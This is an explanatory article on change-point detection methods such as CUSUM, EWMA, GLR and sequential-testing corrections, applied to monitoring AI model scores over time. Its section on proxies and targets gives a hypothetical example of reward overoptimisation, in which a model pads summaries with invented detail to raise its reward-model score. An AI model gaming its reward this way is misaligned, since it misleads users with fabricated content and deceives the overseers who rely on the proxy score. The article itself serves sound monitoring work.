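# Change-point detection for monitoring AI model performance and the gap between a proxy and its target

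## What is monitored, and what counts as a change

Change-point detection is the branch of statistics that provides methods for detecting whether the process behind a series of noisy measurements has changed and, if so, estimating when. Factories use these methods to monitor production lines, and network operators use them to spot intruders. People who build or rely on AI models similarly have to tell a real deterioration in a model's test scores from the day-to-day variation that occurs even when nobody has changed the model.

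The methods grew out of industrial quality control. In 1924 Walter Shewhart, who worked on telephone equipment at Bell Labs, proposed the control chart, which plots a measurement over time with limits three standard deviations either side of its usual mean. A point outside the limits prompts a search for a cause. In the 1940s Abraham Wald developed the sequential test, which examines observations one at a time and stops once the accumulated evidence favours one of two hypotheses strongly enough. E. S. Page's CUSUM (cumulative sum) test of 1954 adds up small deviations, so it can eventually detect a shift too slight to push any single point past Shewhart's limits. Glock, Sobieczky and colleagues (2023) note that statisticians later proved that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay in detecting a change for a given average time between false alarms.

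### The series

The simplest series comes from running a benchmark every day. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes just over 100 short tests (bird photographs, ciphers, transit maps) run on 16 commercial models, most of them daily, for about $50 a run. Companies do this on a larger scale. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) uses 574 runs of a 519-question benchmark, collected over 52 days, on a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users.

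Other series come from real use. A company can use a second language model, called a judge, to score a model's outputs in live conversations. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes the general method, which is to reduce each interaction to one number that summarises reliability, safety or agreement with user feedback, and run the test on that number. For a deployed classifier, such as a spam filter, the natural number is the error rate, but computing it requires correct answers, which may arrive late.

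Training runs also produce series. Developers record the reward the model earns at each step and its score on questions held out of training. These series run over training steps instead of days. Because the values are supposed to change during training, "no change" is harder to define than it is for a finished model.

### Alarms, false alarms and delay

Write *Z*ₜ for the score at time *t*. In the simplest model, which Xie takes from the classical literature, the scores follow one distribution up to an unknown time κ and a different one afterwards. That time κ is the change point. The baseline is the mean and spread of the scores before it, either known or estimated from earlier data. A monitoring rule computes some statistic *W*ₜ from the scores so far and raises an alarm the first time that the statistic exceeds a threshold *b*:

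τ = inf{*t* ≥ 1 : *W*ₜ(*Z*₁, …, *Z*ₜ) > *b*}

A false alarm is an alarm raised when no change has happened. The average run length (ARL) is the expected number of observations before a false alarm if nothing ever changes, and a good rule makes it long. The detection delay is the number of observations between the change and the alarm, and a good rule keeps it short.

An example shows how these two aims conflict. A team tests a model every day on 200 questions that it has not used before, picked at random from a large, stable pool. The model's true pass rate is 80%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a pass rate *p* on *n* independent questions as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.028, or about 2.8 percentage points. The unchanged model will therefore score between roughly 77% and 83% on two days out of three. If its true pass rate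 then falls to 77%, the drop is only about one standard error. A daily score of 77% is now typical, but it would also have been unremarkable before the drop.

Suppose the team uses a one-sided version of Shewhart's rule, which raises an alarm whenever a single day's score drops below a fixed threshold. The table shows the consequences of three thresholds, assuming daily scores are normally distributed.

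| Line below the 80% baseline | Alarm if the score is under | Average days to a false alarm | Average days to an alarm after the fall to 77% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard errors | 74.3% | 44 | 5 |
| 2.5 standard errors | 72.9% | 161 | 12 |
| 3 standard errors | 71.5% | 741 | 31 |

(The normal curve is too kind to the strictest line. A pass rate near 80% has a longer lower tail, so false alarms would come noticeably sooner than every 741 days.)

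Lowering the line makes both noise and real falls less likely to cross it, so under this rule any increase in ARL also delays detection. The right position depends on how many series the team watches and how disruptive an alarm is. An ARL of 44 days may be tolerable for one model, but a dashboard that follows 16 models with daily scores would raise a false alarm about every three days, and people would soon stop reading the alarms.

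A better statistic can improve the trade-off between false alarms and slow detection, but it can't remove it. Shewhart's rule uses only the latest day's results. A week of testing covers 1,400 items, and their average has a standard error of only 1.1 points, so a 3-point fall stands out fairly well. CUSUM also gains from combining days, without fixing the length of the window in advance. Re-testing a growing average every morning would not work, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm.

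### Watching live, and looking back

So far the team has been doing online detection, which means deciding each day, from the data up to that day, whether performance has changed. Offline detection looks for changes in a finished record. Glock and colleagues observe that most change-point methods are offline, so they can use all the data that came after each candidate change point. With 45 days of scores on each side of the 3-point fall to 77%, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the drop is about five standard errors. Having to search for the change point weakens this evidence somewhat, but most of it remains. By then, however, users have had the worse model for six weeks. Offline methods suit the investigation afterwards, when someone wants to date the change and match it to a log of updates.

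Changes also differ in shape, and some are abrupt. In a notice quoted by Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, Anthropic reported that the quality of some Claude Opus 4.1 responses fell at 17:30 UTC on August 25, 2025, after a change to the software that serves the model, and that the problem lasted 56.5 hours. This episode has two change points, one down and one back up. A daily benchmark would have run at most two or three times during the fault, so with the middle line in the table, a 3-point fall of that length would probably not have triggered an alarm.

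Slow drift is harder to detect, because there may be no single moment when performance changes. A model whose score falls by 0.1 percentage points a day takes a month to go from 80% to 77%, and no day looks different from the one before. If a team keeps re-estimating its baseline from recent scores, the baseline can fall along with them and the team may never raise an alarm. But a fixed baseline can become outdated. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) found that model performance changes continuously over time across a range of benchmarks, and that forecasts built from past scores predict future performance better than the past scores alone.

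Glock and colleagues call a change a trend if a predictive model can learn it from past data, and a change point if it cannot. They study wear in machine bearings, where a new part wears fast at first and then more slowly. A standard detector wrongly flags that slowdown as a change point. Their method forecasts the expected curve and applies CUSUM to the difference between forecast and measurement. The same idea seems to fit training runs, where a rising score is the trend and a departure from it is the event of interest. Under this definition, what counts as a change point depends on how good the forecaster is.

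### Fresh items and fixed items

The figure of 2.8 points holds only if the items are new each day. Many teams re-use one set instead, and their scores behave differently. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

Var(average score) = (Var(*x*) + E[σᵢ²]) / *n*

Here *x* is the model's chance of success on a question, which varies because some questions are harder than others, and σᵢ² is the variance that comes from the model answering question *i* differently on different attempts. Using fresh questions each day adds both sources of variance to the day-to-day changes in the score. With a fixed set, the difficulty of the questions stays the same, so only the randomness of the answers contributes.

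The pass rate alone does not show how much spread remains. Take three fixed sets of 200 items, on each of which the model averages 80%. If it always passes the same 160 items and always fails the other 40, its score never moves. If it has an 80% chance on every item, the daily spread is the full 2.8 points. If it always passes 140, always fails 20 and has a 50% chance on each of the remaining 40, the spread is about 1.6 points. A fall to 77% is roughly equal to the spread in the second case but nearly twice the spread in the third. The team therefore has to estimate its baseline spread from repeated runs of an unchanged model. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) describes the direct method, which is to run the whole set several times and take the standard deviation of the averages. Wang warns that this estimate can be quite inaccurate and that using results for individual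 questions improves it substantially. If the model changes between runs, the raw spread mixes noise with real changes, as it would in She and Lin's 574 runs, which followed an agent through continuous development.

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu and colleagues) shows why this baseline is needed. It reports that model scores fluctuated over two weeks in August 2026 and takes this to suggest that "models may both progress and degrade post-deployment". Chance could also explain the fluctuations. For a model that passes 70% of about 105 fixed tests, random variation in its answers can produce a daily spread of up to 4.5 points. The top two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, averaged 73% and 72%, so we would expect them to swap places even if neither had changed. The scores of two DeepSeek models fluctuated most, but these models cannot read images and so took only the 35 text tests, which raises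 the maximum spread to about 6 points. The models may still have changed, but a fluctuation is evidence of change only when it exceeds what an unchanged model would produce, and these fluctuations may well not.

Fixed sets still have advantages. When She and Lin estimated the full 519-question score from 200 questions, random draws missed it by 1.79 points on average, and a fixed subset chosen to span the range of difficulty missed it by 1.40. These errors are measured against the full benchmark in the same run, so they reflect the choice of items and not movement between days. A fixed set also lets the team see which items changed. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) points out that an average nets gains against losses, so a model can start failing some questions and improve on others while its score stays the same.

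Wang stresses that re-running the same questions cannot show how much the score would differ on another, equally good set, so a change on 200 fixed items is strictly a change on those items. Fixed items can also leak into training data, and the score then rises because the model has already seen the questions. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues keep their tests unpublished for this reason. Fresh items avoid the leak but depend on a stable source. Thomas and colleagues found that the text of the web shifts over time, so if each day's questions come from that day's web pages, the pass rate can change even if the model hasn't.

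### Proxy, target and gap

Even a well-measured score may be the wrong one to monitor. A proxy is a score that is easy to measure or that training pushes upward, and its target is the quality or capability it is meant to represent. Suppose a developer trains a model to write summaries, using rewards from a reward model, a second network that predicts how much people will like a text. Early in training, the summaries improve as the reward rises. Later, the model learns to write long, confident summaries padded with invented detail, because these earn higher rewards. The reward goes from 60 to 70 to 80 on a 100-point scale. Careful human readers score the same summaries 60, then 64, then 55 on the same scale, a final drop that a chart of the reward alone would not show.

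The gap is the proxy score minus the target score on the same outputs, and here it goes from 0 to 6 to 25. A change-point test can run on this series. At the middle reading, the gap has already widened although quality is still improving. A widening gap is therefore a different event from a falling target score, though it is often an early sign of one, as in the pattern researchers call reward overoptimisation.

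The subtraction makes sense only on a common scale, which can take work to construct. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, compared the automated grader of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, with project maintainers' judgements of whether they would accept the same fixes. The grader passes all the human-written reference solutions, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each pass rate by the corresponding rate for the reference solutions, so a raw maintainer acceptance rate of 34% becomes 50%. Without this adjustment, part of the apparent gap would only have reflected the maintainers' strictness.

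### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm is evidence that a series has changed, but not of why it changed. Xie lists the possible sources of change for a deployed language model: the prompts users send, the model itself, the documents it retrieves, the tools it calls, the feedback it gets and the policy on what it should refuse. If users start asking harder questions, the judge's scores fall and the alarm is correct, even though the model hasn't changed.

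Several causes can also overlap. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding assistant in March and April 2026 to three changes. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once sat idle for over an hour. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Because each change affected different traffic on a different schedule, together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline, which Anthropic at first found hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Its internal evaluations also did not reproduce the problem at first. Weeks of testing had shown no regression from the instruction to keep answers short. Engineers found its effect only when they removed lines from the prompt and ran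 a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed that the instruction caused a 3% drop.

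## How the CUSUM test works

Each day, CUSUM takes the score's shortfall from the baseline, subtracts a fixed allowance, and adds the result to a running total, which is reset to zero if it would become negative. Both the allowance and the reset come from comparing how likely each new score would be if the model had changed with how likely it would be if it had not.

### From likelihood ratio to running sum

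Suppose the team knows the distribution of scores before the change, *f*₀, and after it, *f*₁. The likelihood ratio *f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*) measures how many times more probable a score *x* is under the second distribution than under the first. Its logarithm is convenient because, when days are independent, the evidence from several days is simply the sum of the daily terms:

ℓ(*x*) = log(*f*₁(*x*) / *f*₀(*x*))

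Wald's sequential test adds these terms until the sum reaches an upper limit, which favours *f*₁, or a lower limit, which favours *f*₀. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) recounts the 1948 proof that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, whether the data come from *f*₀ or *f*₁. But Wald's test assumes that all the data come from one distribution, whereas a monitored model may perform well for 100 days and then get worse.

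Simply letting the sum run on does not work either. As Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, explain, ℓ is negative on average before the change and positive after it. The sum therefore sinks for as long as the model is healthy, and after a long quiet period it has a deep hole to climb out of. CUSUM measures how far the sum has risen from its lowest point:

*W*ₙ = max over *j* of [ℓ(*x*ⱼ) + … + ℓ(*x*ₙ)], or 0 if every such sum is negative

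Here *j* is a candidate for the first day after the change, so *W*ₙ is the evidence for a change on the best-supported date. The team need not try every date. Once the evidence since some date has gone negative, starting afresh tomorrow always gives a higher total, so the earlier days can be forgotten. The whole calculation then reduces to one line:

*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + ℓ(*x*ₙ))

The CUSUM test works for any pair of distributions. To detect a fall in the pass rate from 80% to 77% using single test items, it adds log(0.23/0.20) = 0.140 to the sum for each failed item and subtracts 0.038 for each passed item. With 200 items a day, an average day before the fall has 40 failures and lowers the sum by 0.52, while an average day after the fall has 46 failures and raises it by 0.54.

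Daily scores are easier to handle as approximately normal. If the mean falls from a baseline μ to μ − δ and the standard deviation stays at σ, the squared terms in the two normal densities cancel and leave

ℓ(*x*) = (δ/σ²) × [(μ − *x*) − δ/2]

The factor δ/σ² is the same every day, so dropping it changes only the units of the threshold. What remains is the usual form of CUSUM for a fall in a mean:

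*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + (μ − *x*ₜ) − *k*), with an alarm when *S*ₜ ≥ *h*

*k* is half the shift the team wants to catch. This puts the break-even score halfway between the old and new means, and any score below it is more probable after the change than before. If *k* were 0, the sum for an unchanged model would have no tendency to fall and would reach any threshold fairly soon by chance. If *k* were the full shift δ, the sum would have no tendency to rise after the change. The lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) give half a standard deviation as the common default, which suits a shift of one standard deviation.

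### Ten days of scores

In the running example, the standard error of a daily score is 2.8 points, so the default *k* is 1.4 points. The threshold *h* is five standard errors, or 14.1 points. The break-even score is 78.6%. While the true pass rate is 80%, the sum falls by an average of 1.4 points a day until it reaches zero. If the pass rate drops to 77%, the sum rises by an average of 1.6 points a day. The next section explains how to choose *h* for a required false-alarm rate.

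The scores below are invented. The true pass rate falls to 77% after day 3.

| Day | Score | Shortfall from 80% | Shortfall minus 1.4 | Running sum *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.5% | −1.5 | −2.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 77.5% | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 82.0% | −2.0 | −3.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 76.0% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 78.5% | 1.5 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 75.0% | 5.0 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| 7 | 79.5% | 0.5 | −0.9 | 5.4 |
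| 8 | 75.5% | 4.5 | 3.1 | 8.5 |
| 9 | 74.5% | 5.5 | 4.1 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 76.0% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 15.2 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the seventh day of reduced performance. No score in the table is below 74.3%, so even a single-day limit of two standard errors would not have triggered an alarm. The good score on day 7 reduces the sum by less than a point.

CUSUM also uses the same sum to estimate when the change happened. The sum was last at zero on day 3, so day 4 is the best-supported first day of the change. That is correct in this example, but a high score by chance just after a real fall can return the sum to zero and make the estimate too late.

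Without the reset, 100 quiet days would have left the sum at about −140 points before the fall. It would then gain 1.6 points a day and take nearly three months just to get back to zero.

### Comparison with a limit on single days

The documentation for SAS statistical software tabulates ARLs for one-sided CUSUM tests. The next table compares its figures for *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 standard errors with those for a rule that raises an alarm when one day's score is more than three standard errors low. The second column of waiting times is calculated from the normal distribution.

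| True fall | Average days to alarm, CUSUM | Average days to alarm, single-day limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 931 | 741 |
| 0.7 points (0.25 standard errors) | 142 | 336 |
| 1.4 points (0.5) | 38 | 161 |
| 2.8 points (1) | 10.4 | 44 |
| 5.7 points (2) | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 8.5 points (3) | 2.6 | 2.0 |

CUSUM detects a fall of one standard error about four times as fast as the single-day limit and raises fewer false alarms. JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance of a control chart*, a tutorial from another statistics software company, gives the same two delays, 10.4 for CUSUM and 43.96 for the single-day limit. The 3-point fall in the earlier example is slightly more than one standard error, and scores spread a little more at 77% than at 80%, so the single-day limit took 31 days there instead of 44. CUSUM takes about 9 days for the same fall.

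CUSUM loses its advantage over the single-day limit when the fall is large. A fall of 8.5 points brings the average score down to the single-day limit, so that rule catches it in two days, while CUSUM usually needs two or three days for its sum to reach the threshold. A team concerned about both small and large falls can run both rules, though the combined ARL is somewhat shorter. Watching for rises as well as falls also shortens the ARL, because it requires a second running sum. SAS's figure for the pair is 465 days to a false alarm, half the figure for one sum.

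### In what sense CUSUM is optimal

Page proposed CUSUM because it was easy to run and performed well. The proofs came later, and they required a definition of delay that did not depend on where the sum happened to be when the change occurred. A change will trigger an alarm almost at once if the sum is already at 12, but will take longer to detect if the sum is at zero.

In 1971, Gary Lorden proposed judging each rule by its worst-case delay, which is the largest average delay across every possible change time and every possible sequence of scores before it. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) describes this as the longest average delay guaranteed regardless of the data before the change. For CUSUM, the average delay is longest when the earlier scores leave the sum at zero, because a higher sum is closer to the alarm threshold. SAS's figure of 10.4 days is for a sum starting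 at zero, so it is the worst-case delay.

Lorden proved that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal, which means that as the required ARL grows, the ratio of its worst-case delay to the shortest achievable one approaches 1. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal for any required ARL, so no rule that meets the requirement has a shorter worst-case delay.

Lorden's criterion is severe. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) derives it by letting the time of the change depend on the data in the most harmful way possible, as if an opponent read the scores and chose the moment. Software updates are presumably not timed that way. The proof also requires independent scores and known distributions before and after the change. The worst case covers only the timing of the change and the scores before it, not the size of the change. A CUSUM designed for a 2.8-point fall is optimal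 for a fall of that size, but the theorem guarantees nothing about a fall of 1 point.

The theory also provides a formula for the delay:

delay ≈ log(ARL) / *I*

Here *I* is the information per observation, which is the average of ℓ(*x*) after the change (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). For a normal mean it equals δ²/(2σ²), which is 0.5 for a shift of one standard error. With an ARL of 931 days the formula gives 6.84/0.5 = 13.7 days, about a third more than the true 10.4. It overestimates the delay because it sets the threshold to log(ARL), a very cautious choice that guarantees at least the required ARL. For a threshold of 5, the guarantee is only *e*⁵ ≈ 148 days between false alarms, while the actual figure is 931.

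The formula predicts changes in the delay much better than the delay itself. In SAS's table, raising *h* from 4 to 6 standard errors lengthens the ARL from 335 to 2,553 days. The formula predicts 4.1 extra days of delay, and the table shows 4.0. Lengthening the ARL therefore adds fairly little delay with CUSUM, and in the running example a tenfold increase adds under five days. Small shifts take much longer to detect because information grows with the square of δ, so a fall half as large takes about four times as long. Daily information also grows in proportion to the number of items tested. Testing 400 items a day instead of 200 roughly halves the delay in days, though the number of items tested after the change stays about the same.

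### Variants

**EWMA**, the exponentially weighted moving average, replaces the reset with gradual forgetting. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, write it as

*M*ₜ = λ*M*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)*x*ₜ

and raise an alarm when *M*ₜ is too many standard deviations from the baseline. (Many textbooks attach λ to the new score instead, so a value copied from one source can mean the opposite in another.) With λ = 0.9 in their notation, the random spread of the average settles at about 0.65 points, against 2.8 for a daily score, and a 3-point fall eventually stands out clearly. But the average has covered only about two thirds of the fall after ten days. It can also start from the wrong side. If recent scores happened to be high, the average must first come back down to the baseline, whereas CUSUM would have been at zero.

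The **Page–Hinkley** test, common in software for data streams, is CUSUM in a different notation. It never resets the sum but compares it with its lowest value so far, which gives the same result as resetting it. In practice, though, implementations usually measure deviations from the running mean of the data instead of a fixed baseline. This lets a team start without a baseline study, but after a real fall in scores, the running mean starts to fall too.

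**Shiryaev–Roberts** changes how the test treats the unknown date. CUSUM takes the single best-supported date, and Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the likelihood ratios for all of them. With *L*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*), the recursion is

*R*ₙ = (1 + *R*ₙ₋₁) × *L*(*x*ₙ)

*Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) explains that the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure has the shortest average delay when the change comes long after monitoring began, while CUSUM has the shortest delay in Lorden's worst case. Most teams monitoring a model seem closer to the first situation. The choice hardly matters when false alarms are rare, though, because the two delays then follow the same formula to a first approximation, as Veeravalli and Banerjee show.

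All of these tests need some idea of the shift in advance. The **generalised likelihood ratio** (GLR) estimates its size from the data as well as its date. For a fall in a normal mean, it computes

*G*ₙ = max over *j* of [(μ − average of *x*ⱼ, …, *x*ₙ) × √(*n* − *j* + 1) / σ]

To compute the GLR statistic, the team takes every possible start date for the change, averages the scores since then, and measures how many standard errors that average lies below the baseline. The statistic is the largest of these values, which on day 10 of the example is 3.3, for a start on day 4. Lorden showed that, for very long ARLs, GLR detects a shift of any size about as quickly as a CUSUM designed for exactly that size. At everyday ARLs it is somewhat slower than that CUSUM, because fitting any size gives noise more ways to look like a change. GLR has no one-line recursion, so the computer must keep the old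 scores and redo the maximisation each day. This takes very little computation for one score a day. A service that scores every request needs more, but a version limited to a recent window can do nearly as well.

Machine-learning researchers developed two further detectors for classifiers that receive correct answers one at a time. The **Drift Detection Method** (DDM) tracks the error rate *p* over all *i* items so far and its standard error *s* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*i*). It stores *p*ₘᵢₙ and *s*ₘᵢₙ, the values of *p* and *s* when their sum was lowest. It issues a warning when *p* + *s* reaches *p*ₘᵢₙ + 2*s*ₘᵢₙ and declares drift at *p*ₘᵢₙ + 3*s*ₘᵢₙ. DDM treats a rise in the error rate as a sign that the data have changed, because a learning classifier's error rate should fall or hold steady as it sees more data.

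DDM doesn't require a baseline study, but it calculates its error rate over the entire past, so a long stable history slows detection. Suppose a model processes 200 items a day and its error rate rises from a steady 20% to 23%. DDM takes about 25 days to declare drift if the rise comes after 100 days, and about 64 if it comes after 1,000. CUSUM takes about 9 days in either case, so DDM looks like a poor choice for a finished model with a known baseline.

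**ADWIN** (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent scores and repeatedly splits it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of two large enough parts differ by more than chance would explain, it signals a change and drops older scores from the window. Otherwise, the window grows. The team doesn't have to specify a baseline or a shift size. ADWIN sets the threshold for a change with Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that relies only on the scores having a limited range. This makes it widely applicable, but less sensitive than a test that accounts for how much the scores actually vary.

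### Where the assumptions fail

CUSUM's tabulated ARLs assume independent scores. Fresh items drawn at random each day from a stable pool come close to this. But neighbouring checkpoints of a training run share most of their learned parameters, and many of a service's users return the next day, so scores from neighbouring checkpoints or consecutive days tend to be high or low together. A shortfall on one day is then less likely to be offset the next. Suppose each day's deviation has a correlation of 0.3 with the day before, fading geometrically after that. The variance of a long sum is then nearly twice what it would be with independent scores, and a rough random-walk calculation cuts the ARL from 931 days to about 100. The team would get about nine times as many false alarms, even though the daily spread of scores looks normal.

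The remedy Veeravalli and Banerjee describe is to replace each score's likelihood with its likelihood given the scores before it. In practice, this means forecasting today's score from the previous ones and applying CUSUM to the forecast errors, much as Glock and colleagues did for worn bearings. With a suitable model of the dependence, the approach remains optimal for long ARLs, but a poor forecasting model brings back the original problem.

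A badly estimated baseline does as much damage, and is probably more common. SigmaXL, which sells a statistics add-in for Excel, notes that the ARL figures assume a known mean and standard deviation. A team that averages 16 days of scores gets a baseline with a standard error of 0.7 points, a quarter of the daily standard deviation, and cannot tell whether the estimate is too high or too low. If it is 0.7 points too high, an unchanged model's scores appear to have fallen by 0.7 points, and according to SAS's table, the test gives a false alarm every 142 days on average instead of every 931. If it is 0.7 points too low, false alarms become very rare, but a real fall of 2.8 points looks like one of 2.1 and takes an average of 17 days to detect instead of 10.

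Collecting more baseline data helps only slowly. After 100 days, an ordinary error in the unlucky direction still reduces the ARL to a little over 400 days. The ARL also falls by about half if the true standard deviation is 10% larger than the team's estimate. That risk is greatest for fixed test sets and judges' scores, where the standard deviation can't be calculated from the pass rate alone. It makes sense to collect a large baseline before monitoring begins, for instance by running 20,000 items at once instead of over 100 days.

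Updating the baseline continuously can make the test miss a sudden fall. Suppose the baseline is the average of the previous 14 days and scores fall to 77%. Each new day brings the baseline closer to the lower scores, and after eight days the daily shortfall drops below *k*. By then the sum has gained only about 7 points on average, half the rise needed for an alarm, and it starts to decrease. The test will never detect the fall unless random variation triggers an alarm.

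Slow drift is worse still under a moving baseline. A model that loses 0.1 points a day is always about 0.75 points below its average for the previous fortnight. That is less than *k*, so the sum keeps returning to zero, and the model could lose 10 points in 100 days without an alarm. With a fixed baseline, CUSUM detects the same drift tolerably well. The shortfall passes 1.4 points after two weeks, and even ignoring noise, which helps detection, the sum reaches the threshold around day 31, when the model is about 3 points down. Knoth's *Statistical Process Control* (2024), an R package, can compute run lengths under drift for teams that want exact figures.

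The CUSUM test is slow to detect falls much smaller than the team planned for. A fall of exactly *k*, here 1.4 points, leaves the sum with no trend, so it reaches the threshold only through random variation, after 38 days on average. If the fall is smaller still, the sum drifts downward even though the model is worse. A smaller *k* shortens these delays. With *k* = 0.25 and *h* = 8 standard errors, SAS lists 29 days for the 1.4-point fall and 84 instead of 142 for a 0.7-point fall. Part of this gain comes from a shorter ARL, now 737 days. The 2.8-point fall takes 11.4 days to detect, only one day more than before, so a smaller *k* is a reasonable precaution when the team does not know how large a fall to expect.

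A smaller *k* does not help detect changes that end quickly. A 3-point fall that lasts three days, a little longer than the Claude Opus 4.1 fault, adds about 5 points to the sum, which then falls back within a few days. By SAS's figures, a fall must be around 7 points for CUSUM to detect it within about three days. A team needs more items per day to catch smaller faults that quickly.

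## Repeated looks and how alarm thresholds are set

In the running example, CUSUM raised an alarm when its sum reached five standard errors. A team choosing its own threshold has to decide how many false alarms it can accept and account for checking the series every day.

### A 5% test repeated on growing data

Suppose the team uses a simpler method than CUSUM. Each morning it averages all the scores so far and tests, at the 5% level, whether the average differs from 80%. An unchanged model has a 5% chance of failing this test on any given morning, but a higher chance of failing it at least once over several mornings.

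Medical researchers faced the same problem in clinical trials, because they want to stop a trial as soon as one treatment is clearly better. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe set out to calculate how quickly the chance of a false result grows. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the figures for normally distributed data. The table compares them with the figures for tests that each use new data, calculated as 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

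| Number of 5% tests | Chance of at least one false alarm, same growing data | Same, new data for each test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | almost 100% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% |

The chance of a false alarm grows more slowly when each test adds new scores to the old ones than when each test uses separate data, because consecutive tests share most of their scores and so tend to agree. *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2020) shows this with series of 100 random values whose mean never changes. It tests each series after the 20th value and again after every later value, for a total of 81 tests. About 23% of the series produce at least one false alarm, against 98% if the tests had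 used separate data. The average series has about four significant results, as expected from 81 tests at the 5% level, but these all fall in the 23% of series with false alarms, which have about 18 each. Waiting a day to see whether a result is still significant is therefore a weak safeguard.

The chance of a false alarm reaches 100% in the end because tests far enough apart are almost independent. The first 10 days make up only 1% of a 1,000-day record, and if their average is off by one standard error, that shifts the test statistic on day 1,000 by only a tenth of a standard error. The test on day 1,000 therefore has almost a new 5% chance of a false alarm, and so does the one on day 100,000. An endless series contains infinitely many such tests, so the model is certain to fail one eventually, although it may take an extremely long time.

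### Corrections for a planned number of looks

If the team knows how many times it will test, it can make each test stricter. Suppose the team has just updated the model and plans to test the running average every morning for ten days, with a total false-alarm probability of 5%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of looks, so each test uses 0.5%. This is safe however the looks are related, but it is stricter than necessary when they overlap. Pocock's correction takes the overlap into account and finds the single level that gives exactly 5% overall. For ten looks that level is 1.06%. (McPherson had arrived at almost the same figure, 1.07%, in 1974, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.)

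Pocock applies his correction to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, with five looks and a required significance level of 1.58%. At the last look, the difference between the treatments was significant at 5% but not at 1.58%. A researcher who had looked only once could have claimed a difference, but because there were five looks, Pocock calls the result "interesting but inconclusive".

The O'Brien–Fleming correction is very strict at first and relaxes later. As *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* explains, Pocock puts a fixed limit on the standardised difference, while O'Brien and Fleming in effect put a fixed limit on the running sum of the deviations. The next table applies the rules to the running example, using the standard constants for ten looks.

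| Rule | Shortfall needed on day 1 | Day 5 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.5 points | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Bonferroni | 7.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Pocock | 7.2 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 18.7 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

By day 10, O'Brien–Fleming requires hardly more evidence than a single test, which suits a trial expected to run its full course. But on day 1 it would miss a 10-point fall that Pocock's rule would usually catch, so Pocock's rule better suits a team worried about a badly broken update.

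All these rules need a schedule, but alpha spending, which Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced in 1983, is more flexible. The team chooses in advance how much of the 5% it will have used by each stage, for example half of it by the time half the planned items have been tested. At each look, it sets the threshold so that the probability of a first false alarm at that look equals the amount released since the previous look. It can then look on unplanned days, as long as the scores do not influence the timing. This flexibility matters in practice. Peter Armitage, who served on many trial-monitoring committees, writes in *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting* (2013) that he came to doubt that any model of the timing of looks would ever be exactly right.

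These corrections are awkward for a deployed model because it differs from a clinical trial in two ways. A trial has a planned end, whereas a model may be monitored indefinitely, and once the team has used up the whole 5% it cannot raise another alarm. A difference between treatments also exists from the first patient, whereas a model can get worse after a long good record, which then dilutes the fall, as it does with DDM. If the pass rate falls to 77% after 100 good days, ten days later the average of the whole record has dropped by only 0.27 points, which is one standard error. CUSUM avoids this dilution, but it needs a threshold for monitoring with no fixed end.

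### A long run length or a capped probability

A monitor can offer two kinds of protection against false alarms. As before, τ is the time of the alarm, and the subscript ∞ marks a series that never changes. A guarantee on the average run length requires

E∞(τ) ≥ γ

for some chosen number of observations γ. A cap on the probability of ever raising a false alarm requires

P∞(τ < ∞) ≤ α

CUSUM with a fixed threshold gives only the first kind. Each time its sum returns to zero, the test starts over with the same small chance of reaching the threshold before the next return, so a false alarm is certain if monitoring never stops.

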